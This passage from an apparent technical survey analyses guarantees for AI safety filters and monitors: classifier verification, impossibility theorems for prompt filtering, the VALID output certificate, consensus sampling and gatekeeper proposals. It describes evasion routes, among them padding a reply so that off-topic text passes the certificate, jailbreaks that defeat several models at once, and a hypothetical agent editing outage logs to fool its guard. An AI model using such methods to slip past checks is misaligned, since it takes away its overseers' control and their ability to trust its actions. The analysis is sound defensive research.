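The single box was certain to give this result, because it encloses all 10,000 records and some of them score well below both thresholds. The lowest scores were 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama. Kezins and colleagues take these low-scoring records as evidence that the counterexamples are not just a product of empty space. The records are real misses, including a list of crude stereotypes about women, but the researchers found them by running the classifiers on known texts, as in any ordinary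 test. They do not show that any text resembles the corner the formula picks out. The result for the smaller boxes is also hard to interpret, because the grouping method can leave unusual records out of every box, and Kezins and colleagues do not report whether the low-scoring ones were inside.

The boxes also described harmful text poorly. When the researchers built them from 9,900 records and tested them on new ones, Llama's single box contained only 23% of the harmful records, and its smaller boxes contained at most 28%. GPT-2's single box contained 83%, but its reported precision was only 56%, so many benign records fell inside it too. A counterexample in that box could be a benign text that the classifier correctly let through.

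### Whether any prompt reaches the corner

Empty corners are a bigger problem in high dimensions. Llama's vector has 4,096 coordinates, so ten thousand records cannot come close to filling the box. If each coordinate independently raised or lowered z by 1, z at the worst corner would be 4,096 below its value at the centre, while z for a typical text would differ from that value by only about 64.

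Kezins and colleagues' claim that it is fundamentally impossible to turn a counterexample back into text is too strong for a vector that came from a real prompt. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in models that read text from left to right, such as GPT-2 and Llama, different prompts almost surely produce different final vectors. The final vector therefore identifies the prompt in principle. The paper's algorithm recovers the text efficiently from the vectors for every position in the prompt, but the paper leaves efficient recovery from the final vector alone to future work.

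However, a corner might not be the vector of any prompt, because a box contains infinitely many points and there are only finitely many prompts up to a given length. An attacker needs only a harmful prompt whose vector lies in the box, close enough to the corner to score below the threshold, and the formula cannot determine whether one exists.

In *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) prove that the standard layers of a language model can produce almost any output vector if someone can choose the input numbers freely. An attacker who writes a prompt can choose only words, each of which has a fixed vector, and they note that their theorems do not directly apply to that case. They also show that a final normalisation step, which rescales the vector to a standard size, confines every output to a fixed curved surface. If a classifier's head reads the vector after such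 a step, as is common, most corners of a box will be off that surface, so no input could produce them.

### What the coverage percentages assume

Kezins and colleagues also replaced the boxes with a probability distribution. They fitted a Gaussian mixture, which is a set of bell-shaped clouds, to the vectors of the 10,000 harmful records. A weighted sum of Gaussian coordinates is itself Gaussian. A cloud with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ therefore gives z a mean of m = w·μ + b and a variance of s² = wᵀΣw. The share of the cloud that the classifier flags is

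1 − Φ((t − m) / s), where t = ln(τ / (1 − τ)).

Here t is the threshold converted to the scale of z, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The coverage is the average over all the clouds, weighted by their size. At the balanced threshold, it was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT.

The table compares coverage with the results on the 200 test records. The false-block rates follow from the accuracy and recall that Kezins and colleagues report.

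| Classifier and threshold | Modelled coverage | Harmful test records caught | Benign test records blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 0.48 | 55% | 86% | 6% |
| BERT, 0.13 | 100% | 100% | 59% |
| GPT-2, 0.37 | 90% | 85% | 25% |
| GPT-2, 0.15 | 98% | 100% | 83% |
| Llama, 0.80 | 80% | 100% | 3% |

The 100% catch rates are guaranteed because the researchers set those thresholds at the lowest score of any harmful record in the same test. These lower thresholds are also impractical, because with them BERT blocks more than half of the benign records and GPT-2 blocks more than four fifths.

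BERT's two coverage figures imply that the fitted Gaussian puts the average harmful text at a score between 0.48 and 0.50, almost exactly at the balanced threshold. A small change in the threshold or the fit would therefore change the coverage a lot. In the test, BERT caught 86 of 100 records, which gives a 95% interval of about 78% to 92%, far above the fitted Gaussian's 55%. Either the Gaussian has the wrong shape or the test records are easier than the 10,000. The 100% cannot be exact, because a Gaussian always has some probability below any threshold. The record that BERT scored at 0.070 would also get past a threshold of 0.13.

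For Llama, the researchers had too few records to estimate how thousands of coordinates vary together, so they treated the coordinates within each cloud as uncorrelated. In the two-coordinate example, a cloud centred on (1.5, 1.5) with standard deviations of 0.25 and 0.75 has 95.2% coverage at a threshold of 0.5 if the coordinates are uncorrelated, but 99.9% if their correlation is 0.8. A negative correlation would lower the coverage, so Llama's 80% could be too high or too low.

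A simpler method, which makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, would have been to count how many of the 10,000 records the classifiers had scored above the threshold. If 8,000 were, the Clopper-Pearson interval for the catch rate would be 79.2% to 80.8%, provided the records were independent draws from one source. The Gaussian model adds assumptions, and the published figures do not allow for error in the fit, so they are better read as estimates than as certificates. If a company needs a guaranteed average miss rate, the conformal method for setting a threshold is more suitable because it also does not assume a particular shape.

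Like the conformal method, counting and modelling assume that future harmful inputs resemble the sample, which may not be true under attack. Kezins and colleagues also acknowledge that kinds of harm absent from the sample, such as privacy violations, get no certificate. Their regions of hate speech would not help with an email assistant that must not leak customer records.

Even if a box had passed verification, the proof would have covered only the head. The unverified language model in front of it determines which texts land in the box. With Llama, 77% of new hate-speech records landed outside the single box, even though nobody had written them to evade it, so a proof about that box would not have applied to them.

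### Prompts that no fast filter can recognise

Better training might reduce a classifier's misses, but it cannot make a fast input filter work for every model. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) prove that for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a model and a way to generate harmful prompts for it that no filter much faster than the model can tell apart from the harmless ones. If such a filter lets through nearly all the harmless prompts, it must also let through nearly all the harmful ones.

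The theorem has several conditions:

- Time-lock puzzles must exist. These are problems that someone can create quickly but that take a long, fixed amount of computation to solve, even on many computers at once. Cryptographers have good candidates but no proof.
- The filter must run significantly faster than the model. Most filters do, because a large one would add delay and cost.
- There must be many possible harmless prompts, and the filter must accept most of them. Otherwise it could block everything.
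- The model is one that Ball and colleagues construct for the proof. They do not show that the models in use today have this weakness.

Because of the last condition, the result rules out only a filter that is guaranteed to work for every model. Such a guarantee matters most to a regulator or customer who cannot inspect the model. A company could still have a filter that works well for its own model, though it would need evidence about that model.

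The theorem also does not rule out restricting actions. The payments gate checks only the resulting payment, so it doesn't need to detect a hijacking instruction in an email, which may be impossible. Ball and colleagues note that filtering outputs is trivial when it is easy to tell whether an output is harmful. For cases where it is hard, they prove a second impossibility result that applies even to filters slower than the model. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering the company away from certain clients. Checking account numbers against a list would not catch this kind of harm.

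Other impossibility results about prompts have similar gaps. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) is about wrappers that rewrite prompts. Suppose a prompt counts as safe if its risk score is below 0.5, and the wrapper leaves every safe prompt unchanged. Prompts scoring 0.49, 0.499 and so on then stay as they are. If similar prompts must also get similar rewrites, some prompt scoring exactly 0.5 stays unchanged too, even though it does not count as safe. Under further conditions, clearly unsafe prompts also get through. The theorem does not apply to wrappers that can reject prompts or that check outputs.

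Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, extends Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that no set of guardrails can reliably enforce a policy against adversarial prompts. NIST, the US standards agency where Vassilev works, describes the result as covering any finite set of guardrails. Such a result means some prompt will get through, but it doesn't give a failure rate or estimate how hard that prompt is to find.

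Restricting actions has its own limit if one of the permitted actions is running a program. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves that no algorithm can block every program that has a forbidden behaviour and allow every program that does not, unless the behaviour is trivial, meaning that all programs have it or none do. A finite list of banned programs will always miss some, because infinitely many programs have the forbidden behaviour. A finite list of approved programs can avoid misses if someone has verified each one, but it will block many harmless scripts. The payments gate avoids this problem as long as every payment has to go through it, because it does not have to predict what a program will do.

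## An output filter whose bound holds for every prompt

A company that can limit what a model writes does not have to recognise malicious prompts. In *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) built a filter for chatbots that should stick to one topic, such as a health service's assistant that people try to use for advice on tax fraud. For any response, the filter sets an upper limit on the probability that the chatbot will produce it. This limit holds for every possible prompt, including attacks that nobody has invented yet, whereas a calibrated threshold only gives an average over expected inputs. But the limit applies to one exact wording at a time, and a harmful answer can be worded in a vast number of ways.

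### Limits for one response and for a set

Let x be a prompt and y a response. An atomic certificate for y is a number ε_y such that

P(the system returns y | x) ≤ ε_y for every prompt x.

A domain certificate gives a single bound ε for a set F of forbidden responses. ε must be at least ε_y for every y in F, so no prompt can raise the probability of any one forbidden response above ε.

F does not have to contain all off-topic text. Emde and colleagues suggest leaving out text that is harmless and that no attacker would want, such as "The sky is blue" repeated three times. A company might include love poems in F, because people who use its chatbot to write them for free increase its computing costs.

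Nobody can list every member of F, so in practice Emde and colleagues take the largest ε_y in a dataset of off-topic responses. Each atomic certificate is a proved limit, but the domain certificate is proved only for the responses in the dataset.

### Comparing two models

The filter, called VALID, uses two language models. The main model L answers questions. The guide model G is much smaller, is trained only on text about the permitted topic, and never receives the prompt. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

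1. The main model receives prompt x and samples a response y, which is N tokens long.
2. The software calculates L(y|x), the probability of this response under the main model, and G(y), its probability under the guide.
3. It accepts the response if log₂(L(y|x) / G(y)) ≤ kN, where k is a threshold chosen in advance.
4. Otherwise it discards the response and samples another. After T failed attempts, the system declines to answer.

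An off-topic response usually fails the third step because the main model gives it a high probability given the prompt, while the guide, which was trained on nothing similar, gives it a low one.

To derive the bound, take any response y and consider a single attempt. If L(y|x) is greater than 2ᵏᴺ × G(y), the filter always rejects y, so the probability of returning it is zero. If not, the system returns y whenever the main model samples it, which happens with probability L(y|x), and this is at most 2ᵏᴺ × G(y). The same limit therefore holds in both cases. Adding it up over T attempts gives

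P(the system returns y | x) ≤ T × 2ᵏᴺ × G(y).

The bound does not depend on the prompt because the prompt affects only L(y|x), which determines which of the two cases applies. An attacker's best prompt makes a forbidden response as likely as it can be without exceeding the threshold, since the filter rejects anything above it. A prompt such as "repeat after me" makes the response almost certain under the main model, so the filter is certain to reject it.

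The limits don't depend on the main model either, so a company could replace it without recalculating them, although the rate of false blocks would change. But the proof requires L(y|x) to be the probability under the settings used for sampling. A company that rents a model without access to these probabilities cannot run the filter.

### How length, threshold and retries change the bound

In an example from Emde and colleagues, the main model gives every token a probability of 10%. The guide gives each token 5% if the text is on topic and 1% if it is off topic. The main model's probability for each token is therefore 2 times the guide's (1 bit) for on-topic text and 10 times the guide's (3.3 bits) for off-topic text. Any k between 1 and 3.3 bits separates the two.

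For an off-topic response, the bound is T × (2ᵏ × 0.01)ᴺ. The table shows how it changes.

| Tokens (N) | Threshold (k) | Attempts (T) | Highest probability of this response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 95 trillion |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 9.8 million |
| 10 | 2 | 5 | 1 in 19 trillion |
| 10 | 4 | 1 | 1 in 91 million |
| 10 | 6 | 1 | 1 in 87 |
| 10 | 7 | 1 | No limit (the formula gives more than 1) |

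Retries only multiply the bound by T. The threshold affects the bound far more because its effect compounds with every token. The bound is tighter for longer responses as long as 2ᵏ times the guide's typical token probability is below 1.

The threshold grows with response length because the ratio does. With a fixed limit of 10 bits, the filter would reject every on-topic response longer than ten tokens.

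### Tests on three topics

Emde and colleagues tested the method with open models from 2024.

| Permitted topic | Main model | Guide model's parameters | Off-topic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare's plays | Gemma-2-2B | 33.7 million | Film reviews, sentence pairs and an old Bible |
| Computer science news | Gemma-2-2B | 109.3 million | The same, plus newsgroup posts on other subjects |
| Medical questions | Llama-3-8B | 184 million | Questions and answers on non-medical subjects |

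They first set k so that the filter falsely blocked 10% of on-topic responses. In all three tests, 95% of the off-topic responses then had a limit below 1 in 10 billion.

That number is less impressive than it looks, because any particular long text is already very unlikely. It is more informative to compare the certified limit with the probability that the unfiltered model gave the same text after an ordinary prompt. For 99% of the off-topic answers in the medical test, the limit was at least 2 million times lower than that probability, and the median limit was about 10²⁴ times lower. An attack could raise the unfiltered probability, so this comparison probably understates the benefit.

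The results were more mixed for off-topic answers that the main model had generated itself. At a 10% false-block rate, the median limit was 10³³ times lower than the unfiltered probability, but for one answer in ten the limit was at least 10⁸ times higher. At a 1% false-block rate, even the median limit was 10¹⁰ times higher. A limit above the unfiltered probability might still restrain an attacker, but it does not show that the filter improves on the model's ordinary behaviour.

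A company would more likely choose the certificate first and then see how it affects performance. For medical questions, a domain certificate of 1 in 100,000 came with 15% false blocks. Emde and colleagues also measured scores on PubMedQA, a benchmark of medical research questions. A question counted as correct only if the main model chose the right option and the filter accepted the benchmark's written answer. The score fell from 73.4% without a certificate to 66.7% at 1 in 100,000 and 47.7% at 1 in 10 billion.

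The score fell more on a set of medical and biology exam questions, from 37.1% with a certificate of 1, which guarantees nothing, to 14.1% with a certificate of 1 in 10 billion. The guide had learned from PubMedQA's training questions, so the exam results may be closer to what a company would find when its users' writing differs from its training data.

Allowing five attempts instead of one roughly halved the false blocks at most thresholds. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance of rejection, five attempts would reduce false blocks to 0.03%. The observed improvement was much smaller, which suggests that the filter rejects nearly every answer to certain questions.

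Two choices in the tests also make the certificates look stronger. The medical test focused on responses of at least ten tokens, although short replies are the hardest to limit. For the news topic, Emde and colleagues replaced the highest probability in the dataset with the 99.99th percentile, because some repetitive nonsense had the highest probabilities.

The guide does not need to be good at the task. In a toy character-sorting exercise, a small model trained only on the permitted task produced valid answers 60% to 67% of the time, compared with 91% to 93% for the general model, so Emde and colleagues use the small model only to check responses. *Improving LLM Domain Certification with Pretrained Guide Models* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses guides pretrained on general text. Such a guide should predict on-topic answers better, which would allow a lower k, but it may also give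 off-topic text a higher probability, which raises the bound in proportion.

### Many wordings of the same harmful answer

Emde and colleagues suggest that a service handling 10 requests a second could limit forbidden responses to about one a year with a domain certificate of roughly 1 in a billion. But the certificate bounds the probability of each forbidden response separately, so their combined probability can be much higher. If a thousand forbidden responses each had a probability of 1 in a billion, the service's 315 million requests a year could produce about 315 of them. A thousand is a low count, since a single answer with 20 places where either of two synonyms would fit has about a million versions.

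Padding makes the problem worse. In the earlier example with k = 2, an attacker might ask for 27 tokens of health advice followed by 20 tokens on tax fraud. The 20 tokens alone would have a ratio of 66 bits against a threshold of 40, so the filter would reject them. With the padding, the ratio is 93.4 bits and the threshold is 94, so the filter accepts the whole reply. If the main model chooses among ten equally likely tokens at each step, there are 10⁴⁷ such replies. The certified limit on the probability of each is about 1.5 in 10⁴⁷, but the system is certain to return one of them.

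The numbers are artificial, but the weakness is real. Summing the bound over every forbidden response of up to N tokens gives

P(any of them | x) ≤ T × 2ᵏᴺ × G(all of them).

In the padding example, the guide itself would write one of these replies less than once in 10²⁸ attempts, but the factor 2ᵏᴺ is so large that the bound still exceeds 1.

A fixed budget that does not grow with length would avoid this. VALID adapts a method from *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023), by Vyas, Kakade and Barak, which compares a model with one that has never seen a protected work. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) gives the resulting limit for a whole event, such as "the output closely resembles this novel". With a budget of k bits, the event's probability is at most 2ᵏ times its probability under the safe model, however many wordings it covers. If the budget is 10 bits,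 an event with a 1-in-a-million probability under the safe model could happen at most about once in a thousand replies. For a topic filter, however, a fixed budget brings back the false blocks on long answers.

*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) blends a risky model with a safe one at each token instead of rejecting whole responses. It saves unused budget for later tokens, and the total budget holds for every prompt. Across six pairs of models, it removed up to 75% of the measurable difference in copying between the risky and safe models. The main version limits the *average* log ratio, which is a weaker guarantee for rare events than a limit on every response. If an event has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ under the safe model, an average budget of 10 bits still allows it about 10% of the time, whereas a 10-bit limit on every response would keep its probability at or below 2⁻⁹⁰.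 He and colleagues also prove a guarantee for a version with the stricter limit.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) bounds the probability of an unsafe response without needing to define which responses are unsafe. Its algorithm samples a response from one of several models and tends to accept it only if enough of the others also assign it a high probability. After R failed rounds, it abstains. For each prompt, the chance of an unsafe response is at most R times the average chance for the safest s models, where s is chosen in advance. If those models average one unsafe response per million, the limit with ten rounds is 1 in 100,000.

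This protects well against a backdoor planted in one model. But the safe models read the prompt, so a jailbreak that works on all of them raises both the risk and the limit on it. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that even harmless models may agree so rarely that the system seldom answers. VALID's guide never receives the prompt, so it cannot be jailbroken that way.

### The same words in a different context

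Because the guide does not see the prompt, the filter could accept a reply in the wrong context. Emde and colleagues imagine a tax chatbot that may correctly answer "Once a year" when someone asks how often a tax report is due. The filter could accept the same reply when someone asks how often to shower.

The bound makes this unavoidable. If the filter accepts a reply that the main model gives with near certainty to a legitimate question, then 2ᵏᴺ × G(y) must be at least close to 1. The same limit applies to that reply for every other prompt, so it is useless there too.

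The filter may also let through harmful text on the permitted topic. A medical guide may assign about the same probability to "take the tablets with alcohol" as to "do not take the tablets with alcohol". Emde and colleagues say that their guide often cannot distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings, and that the method can keep a model from producing text on other subjects but probably cannot align it.

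### Tool calls

An agent's harmful calls often look ordinary. The payments assistant should be nearly certain to write "pay this supplier €400" when a real invoice arrives, so a filter that allows the payment puts no useful limit on the same call when a forged invoice prompts it. A guide would also give about the same probability to a real supplier's new account number as to an attacker's, because it cannot predict the digits of either. Comparing the number with an approved list is simpler and more reliable, and Ray's algorithm consults a judge only when code cannot check the rule.

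Nobody appears to have extended domain certification to tool calls. The closest method is *Conformal Policy Control*, which also compares an agent's new behaviour with a trusted reference and rejects actions when the ratio is too high. It sets the maximum ratio from records of the trusted policy's actions and their harms, so the user specifies only an acceptable level of risk. It was tested on medical question answering, active learning and the design of biological molecules. However, its guarantee holds only on average, and the reference policy receives the same context as the agent, including any injected text.

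*Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025) deals with structured calls. It runs a model through 1,000 trials on tool-selection tasks drawn from a stated distribution, counts failures such as choosing a tool with administrator rights, and reports a Clopper-Pearson upper limit on the failure rate. Even with no failures, that limit would still be 0.3% per selection, or 15% over 50 selections by the union bound. It also wouldn't cover tasks that an attacker chose from outside the distribution.

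## The gatekeeper proposal for bounding harm in the world

The wrappers described so far limit what an agent writes or does. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose limiting what happens afterwards, so that an operator could say, for example, that an AI's actions have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a blackout. They call a system with such a limit guaranteed safe AI. Besides the AI itself, it has three components:

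- **A world model** describes mathematically how actions affect the world. It takes a state and an action and returns one or more probability distributions over what could happen next.
- **A safety specification** defines which outcomes are acceptable and how likely the others may be.
- **A verifier** proves or calculates a limit on the probability that the AI violates the specification, assuming the world model is right.

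Without a world model, a verifier can only check how the AI's outputs relate to its inputs. In 2024 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started a programme to build all three components. The programme's founding thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), calls the combination a gatekeeper and suggests balancing electricity grids as an early use.

### One change to a power grid

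Suppose an AI proposes lowering a grid's reserve, the spare generating capacity kept ready for the next hour, from 250 to 200 megawatts. An ordinary gate might allow any reduction of up to 100 megawatts, so this call would pass. A gatekeeper would do more work (the numbers are invented):

1. The world model predicts a blackout if demand above the forecast and wind power below it add up to more than the reserve. Weather records put the chance of a wind shortfall above 120 megawatts at no more than 1 in 200,000. People are harder to predict, so the model gives no probabilities for demand and allows any excess from 0 to 80 megawatts. It also includes a 1 in a million chance that a main line fails, which would cause a blackout whatever the reserve.
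2. The specification requires the chance of a blackout in the next hour to be at most 1 in 100,000.
3. The verifier assumes the worst demand, which leaves 120 megawatts of reserve to cover a wind shortfall. By the union bound, the risk is at most 5 + 1 = 6 in a million, so the gatekeeper allows the change.

A reduction of 100 megawatts would also pass the ordinary gate, but it would leave only 70 megawatts to cover a shortfall in wind power. If a shortfall above 70 megawatts has a 1 in 10,000 chance, the gatekeeper blocks the reduction.

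A verifier can repeat this calculation for each action or prove a limit in advance for everything a controller might do. Dalrymple planned to prove the limit in advance, with AI helping to write the world model, search for proofs and train controllers that are easier to verify. A small, formally verified program would check each proof.

Ammann, the programme's new director, writes in the revised thesis *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026) that direct proofs may be out of reach for a neural network that runs a grid. An alternative is to train a second network that assigns a number to each state of the grid. If the number never rises as the grid runs, and every unsafe state has a higher number than the starting state, the grid cannot reach an unsafe state. Such a function is hard to find but much easier to check.

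### From a numeric limit to "harms nobody"

If the gate reads the number correctly and nothing bypasses the gate, the call lowers the reserve by at most 100 megawatts, but whether the call harms anyone depends on much more than those two conditions.

The world model must include every route to harm, or overestimate the risk from those it simplifies. If a software fault can disconnect several wind farms at once and the model leaves this out, the figure of 6 in a million is wrong. The measurements must also be right, because a plant counted towards the reserve may be out for repair. The probabilities must still hold after people adapt to the AI. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of drivers who get used to self-driving cars and become more aggressive around them, which could invalidate an earlier safety record.

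The specification must also describe the harm that matters. A limit on blackouts ignores higher bills and pollution, and it counts a brief interruption the same as a day without power for someone on a home ventilator. Refusing to act can also do harm, since a larger reserve may cost more and burn more fuel. Ammann suggests specifications that compare the risk of an action with the risk of doing nothing. Even then, the result only limits the probability of harm, so it cannot show that an action harms nobody.

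Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for errors in the model. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a controller that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality for n steps with probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With an ε of 1 in 10,000 per hour, the formula guarantees a 42% chance of avoiding harm for a year. As with the care robot's layers, multiplying the hourly probabilities is valid only if ε bounds the chance of failure in each hour given success in the earlier ones. Otherwise, the union bound guarantees just 12%. Reaching 99% for the year by multiplying would take an ε of about 1 in 870,000, and it is hard to see what evidence could support that figure for a model of a whole grid and its users.

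### Acting on the most worrying plausible theory

Another approach is to keep many world models and act on the worst one that the evidence still supports. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare this to a committee whose members each have a theory of the world, where one unknown member is right. If that member is in the minority, the committee's average forecast of harm may be too low, but its highest forecast is always at least as high as the right member's.

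If the method took every conceivable theory seriously, it would rule out nearly every action, so it uses evidence to narrow the set. Each theory starts with a prior probability, which Bayes' rule updates to a posterior probability as data arrive. The update raises the probability of theories that predicted the data well and lowers that of the others. A theory counts as plausible if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and all more probable theories.

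The theorem states that if α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability of at least 1 − δ, at all times and for every action,

P(harm) ≤ the highest probability of harm under any plausible theory.

The proof shows that bad luck rarely makes the true theory look very unlikely. Let W be 1 divided by the true theory's posterior. On average, W never rises as data arrive, so it has at most a δ chance of ever growing by a factor of 1/δ, just as a gambler in a fair game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever multiplying a stake by 20. If W never grows that much, the true theory's posterior stays above δ times its prior, and therefore above α, so the theory remains in the plausible set.

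Unlike Baheri and Wei's certificate, this limit does not depend on a few predicates summarising the past. But the true theory must be on the list with a prior above zero, and choosing α requires knowing how small that prior might be. The calculation also assumes exact posteriors, which are usually impossible to compute for a rich set of theories.

The guarantee can force extreme caution. Suppose the true theory's prior is at least 1 in 1,000 and δ is 5%, so α must be just under 1 in 20,000. After much data, one theory has a posterior of 99.99%, and under it the risk of an action is 1 in a million. Another has the remaining 0.01%, and under it the risk is 50%. The average risk is about 1 in 20,000, but the second theory still counts as plausible because its posterior is above α, so the guaranteed limit is 50%.

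Larger sets of theories make this worse. If a theory's prior probability halves with each binary digit needed to write it down, a true theory of 100 digits starts with a probability of about 1 in 10³⁰. Almost any theory the data have not flatly contradicted would then remain plausible.

Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated slot machine with ten levers that explodes if a payout is too high. There were 1,024 possible payout rules, all equally likely at first, and each of the 10,000 episodes had up to 25 pulls. A 95% guarantee again requires α below about 1 in 20,000. The guard rejected almost every pull when α was close to zero, so there were few explosions but little reward, and it rarely intervened when α was close to 1, so explosions were frequent. A guard that used the average forecast, which does not have the same guarantee, prevented all explosions when the risk limit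 was strict.

The agent might also tamper with the evidence. The theories "harm occurred" and "someone recorded harm" fit the data equally well until the records fail, after which the second fits better. A grid controller that could edit the outage log might therefore lead the guard to treat blackouts as harmless. With a small enough α, both theories stay in the plausible set until the first tampering, so the guard could block that attempt if tampering counts as harm under the first theory. Bengio and colleagues leave open how to turn a written description of harm into a probability, and how to stop an agent from learning to exploit errors in the risk estimate.

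### The dispute over world models

Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model doesn't remove the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches a world that is partly unknown. Hatfield-Dodds supports formal verification as one tool among several, but would rather analyse the threats directly.

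Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, uses the Perseverance Mars lander as an example. Engineers formally verified that bugs in its onboard software would not make that software fail. By one estimate, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so the proof did not cover the other 80%.

Biology is even harder. Dickson argues that precisely predicting how a new virus affects people would require simulating a human body, which has around 36 trillion cells, for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes.

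Not all of Dalrymple and colleagues' proposals need such a simulation. One is a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. It requires a list of sequences and a secure machine, but a list of known pathogens would miss new ones. Dickson's objection does apply to another of their examples, an AI that keeps the risk of harmful uses below a limit for any DNA sequence.

Ammann replies to critics that a model can be accurate without being exact. "Demand will exceed the forecast by 0 to 80 megawatts" may be true even though it predicts no particular value. For viruses, Ammann suggests checking whether any viral protein could help the virus enter human cells, instead of simulating the whole body. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies.

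Dalrymple and colleagues add that any approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a regulator can at least challenge them if they are written down in a model. They also argue that if an AI could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, that would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This second argument is less convincing, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a guarantee has to cover every route to harm. The AI's own model might also be one that no human could audit.

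The proposal's practical safeguard is to monitor the system for signs that the model is wrong and, if they appear, switch to a trusted backup controller. The AI can also run for a limited period, then stop unless the verifier approves another period. These measures help if the error becomes visible while the backup can still prevent harm.

Defining harm remains difficult even with a good world model. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on who follows it and their circumstances, and people disagree about borderline cases. A measurable substitute for harm may work until an AI optimises for it. Ammann accepts that natural language is too open a domain for this approach and does not propose it for chatbots. The approach therefore excludes much of what the email assistant writes.

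### Safety at the cost of usefulness

A cautious model can make a guarantee valid but useless. If the grid model allowed demand to exceed the forecast by up to 200 megawatts, the gatekeeper would have to reject the 50-megawatt reduction, because any wind shortfall could then cause a blackout. Engineers can narrow the range only if they have evidence that demand will stay within the narrower one.

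Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicitly written, verified software can compete with machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. If it can't, companies would have a reason to use the unverified system. Building only passive tools would not solve this, since a user can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and carrying out the answer.

Dalrymple's 2024 thesis argued that countries might agree to use powerful AI only inside guaranteed systems, even if these did not match unrestricted ones. The systems would have to deliver more than 5% of unrestricted AI's potential value in the meantime and, within 15 years, make it safe to use superhuman agents fully. These figures come from a simplified model of international competition. By 2026, Ammann considered a timely agreement less likely. A gatekeeper also does not limit harm from AI whose owner runs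 it without one.

### What ARIA has built

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes a £59 million programme that has changed considerably since 2024.

| Part of the original plan | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Languages and tools for models, specifications and proofs | Continuing, with a wider scope |
| £18 million for machine learning | Cancelled, with the money moved to tools |
| Gatekeepers in critical physical systems | Second funding call cancelled; first-phase projects run to their planned end |
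| International consensus on using gatekeepers | No longer a near-term aim |

The machine-learning work ended because general-purpose models were improving faster than expected. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that many of the abilities the programme was meant to develop seemed likely to arrive without it. ARIA had also planned around the hypothesis that the most dangerous AI might not be openly available, which it now considers false.

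The work so far is mostly groundwork, and none of the results on ARIA's page is a gatekeeper controlling a live system. ARIA lists 22 theory projects, intended to produce a common mathematical language for world models, specifications and proofs. The software toolkit is still in development. Nine teams received funding for the first phase of applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One team, working on medicine supply chains, interviewed more than 80 professionals and built a library of mathematical models.

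ARIA's new priority is secure software. It is spending £22 million on eight projects that use AI to help prove the security of widely used software and hardware, including code on millions of Android devices. ARIA's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* describes the work as a series of eight-week sprints, so that teams can adjust their goals as they go.

HACMS, an earlier US military research programme, provides good evidence that such proofs can work. Its formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. The obstacle to verifying larger systems was the labour needed to write the proofs, which AI may reduce.

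A proof about software also needs a much smaller world model, mainly of what the hardware does and what an attacker can reach. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration in 2025 was a verified firewall for connections between critical systems such as power grids. A proof could show that the firewall passes only authorised traffic, but an authorised command could still cause a blackout. Ammann hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve, though the programme is due to end in late 2027.

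## How the number of quantities checked affects the guarantee

A gatekeeper for a power grid has to track far more quantities than a gate that compares account numbers with a list. It may seem that a guarantee must get weaker with every quantity added, but that depends on what someone is counting. Researchers use the word "dimension" for at least four things:

- **The number of predicates.** Each new yes-or-no fact doubles the number of abstract states in a shield's table.
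- **The number of possible results of an action.** More possible results make the probabilities in each row of the table harder to estimate.
- **The width of a learned representation.** Each extra coordinate gives an attacker another direction to push in.
- **The length of an episode.** Each extra action is another chance to fail.

Checking another quantity can strengthen a guarantee in one way and weaken it in another. A guarantee can be strong because it covers many situations, has a tiny probability of failure, or rules out most of the harm that people care about. A proved account check covers every possible input and never fails if its trusted base works, but it prevents only one kind of harm. A calibrated judge can cover leaks of private data in any wording, but it may miss 5% of them on average.

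### What another predicate costs

A shield's table has one row for each pair of an abstract state and an action type. With ten action types, five predicates give 2⁵ × 10 = 320 rows, and ten predicates give 2¹⁰ × 10 = 10,240. Recording 1,000 outcomes per row therefore takes 320,000 logged actions with five predicates and 10.24 million with ten.

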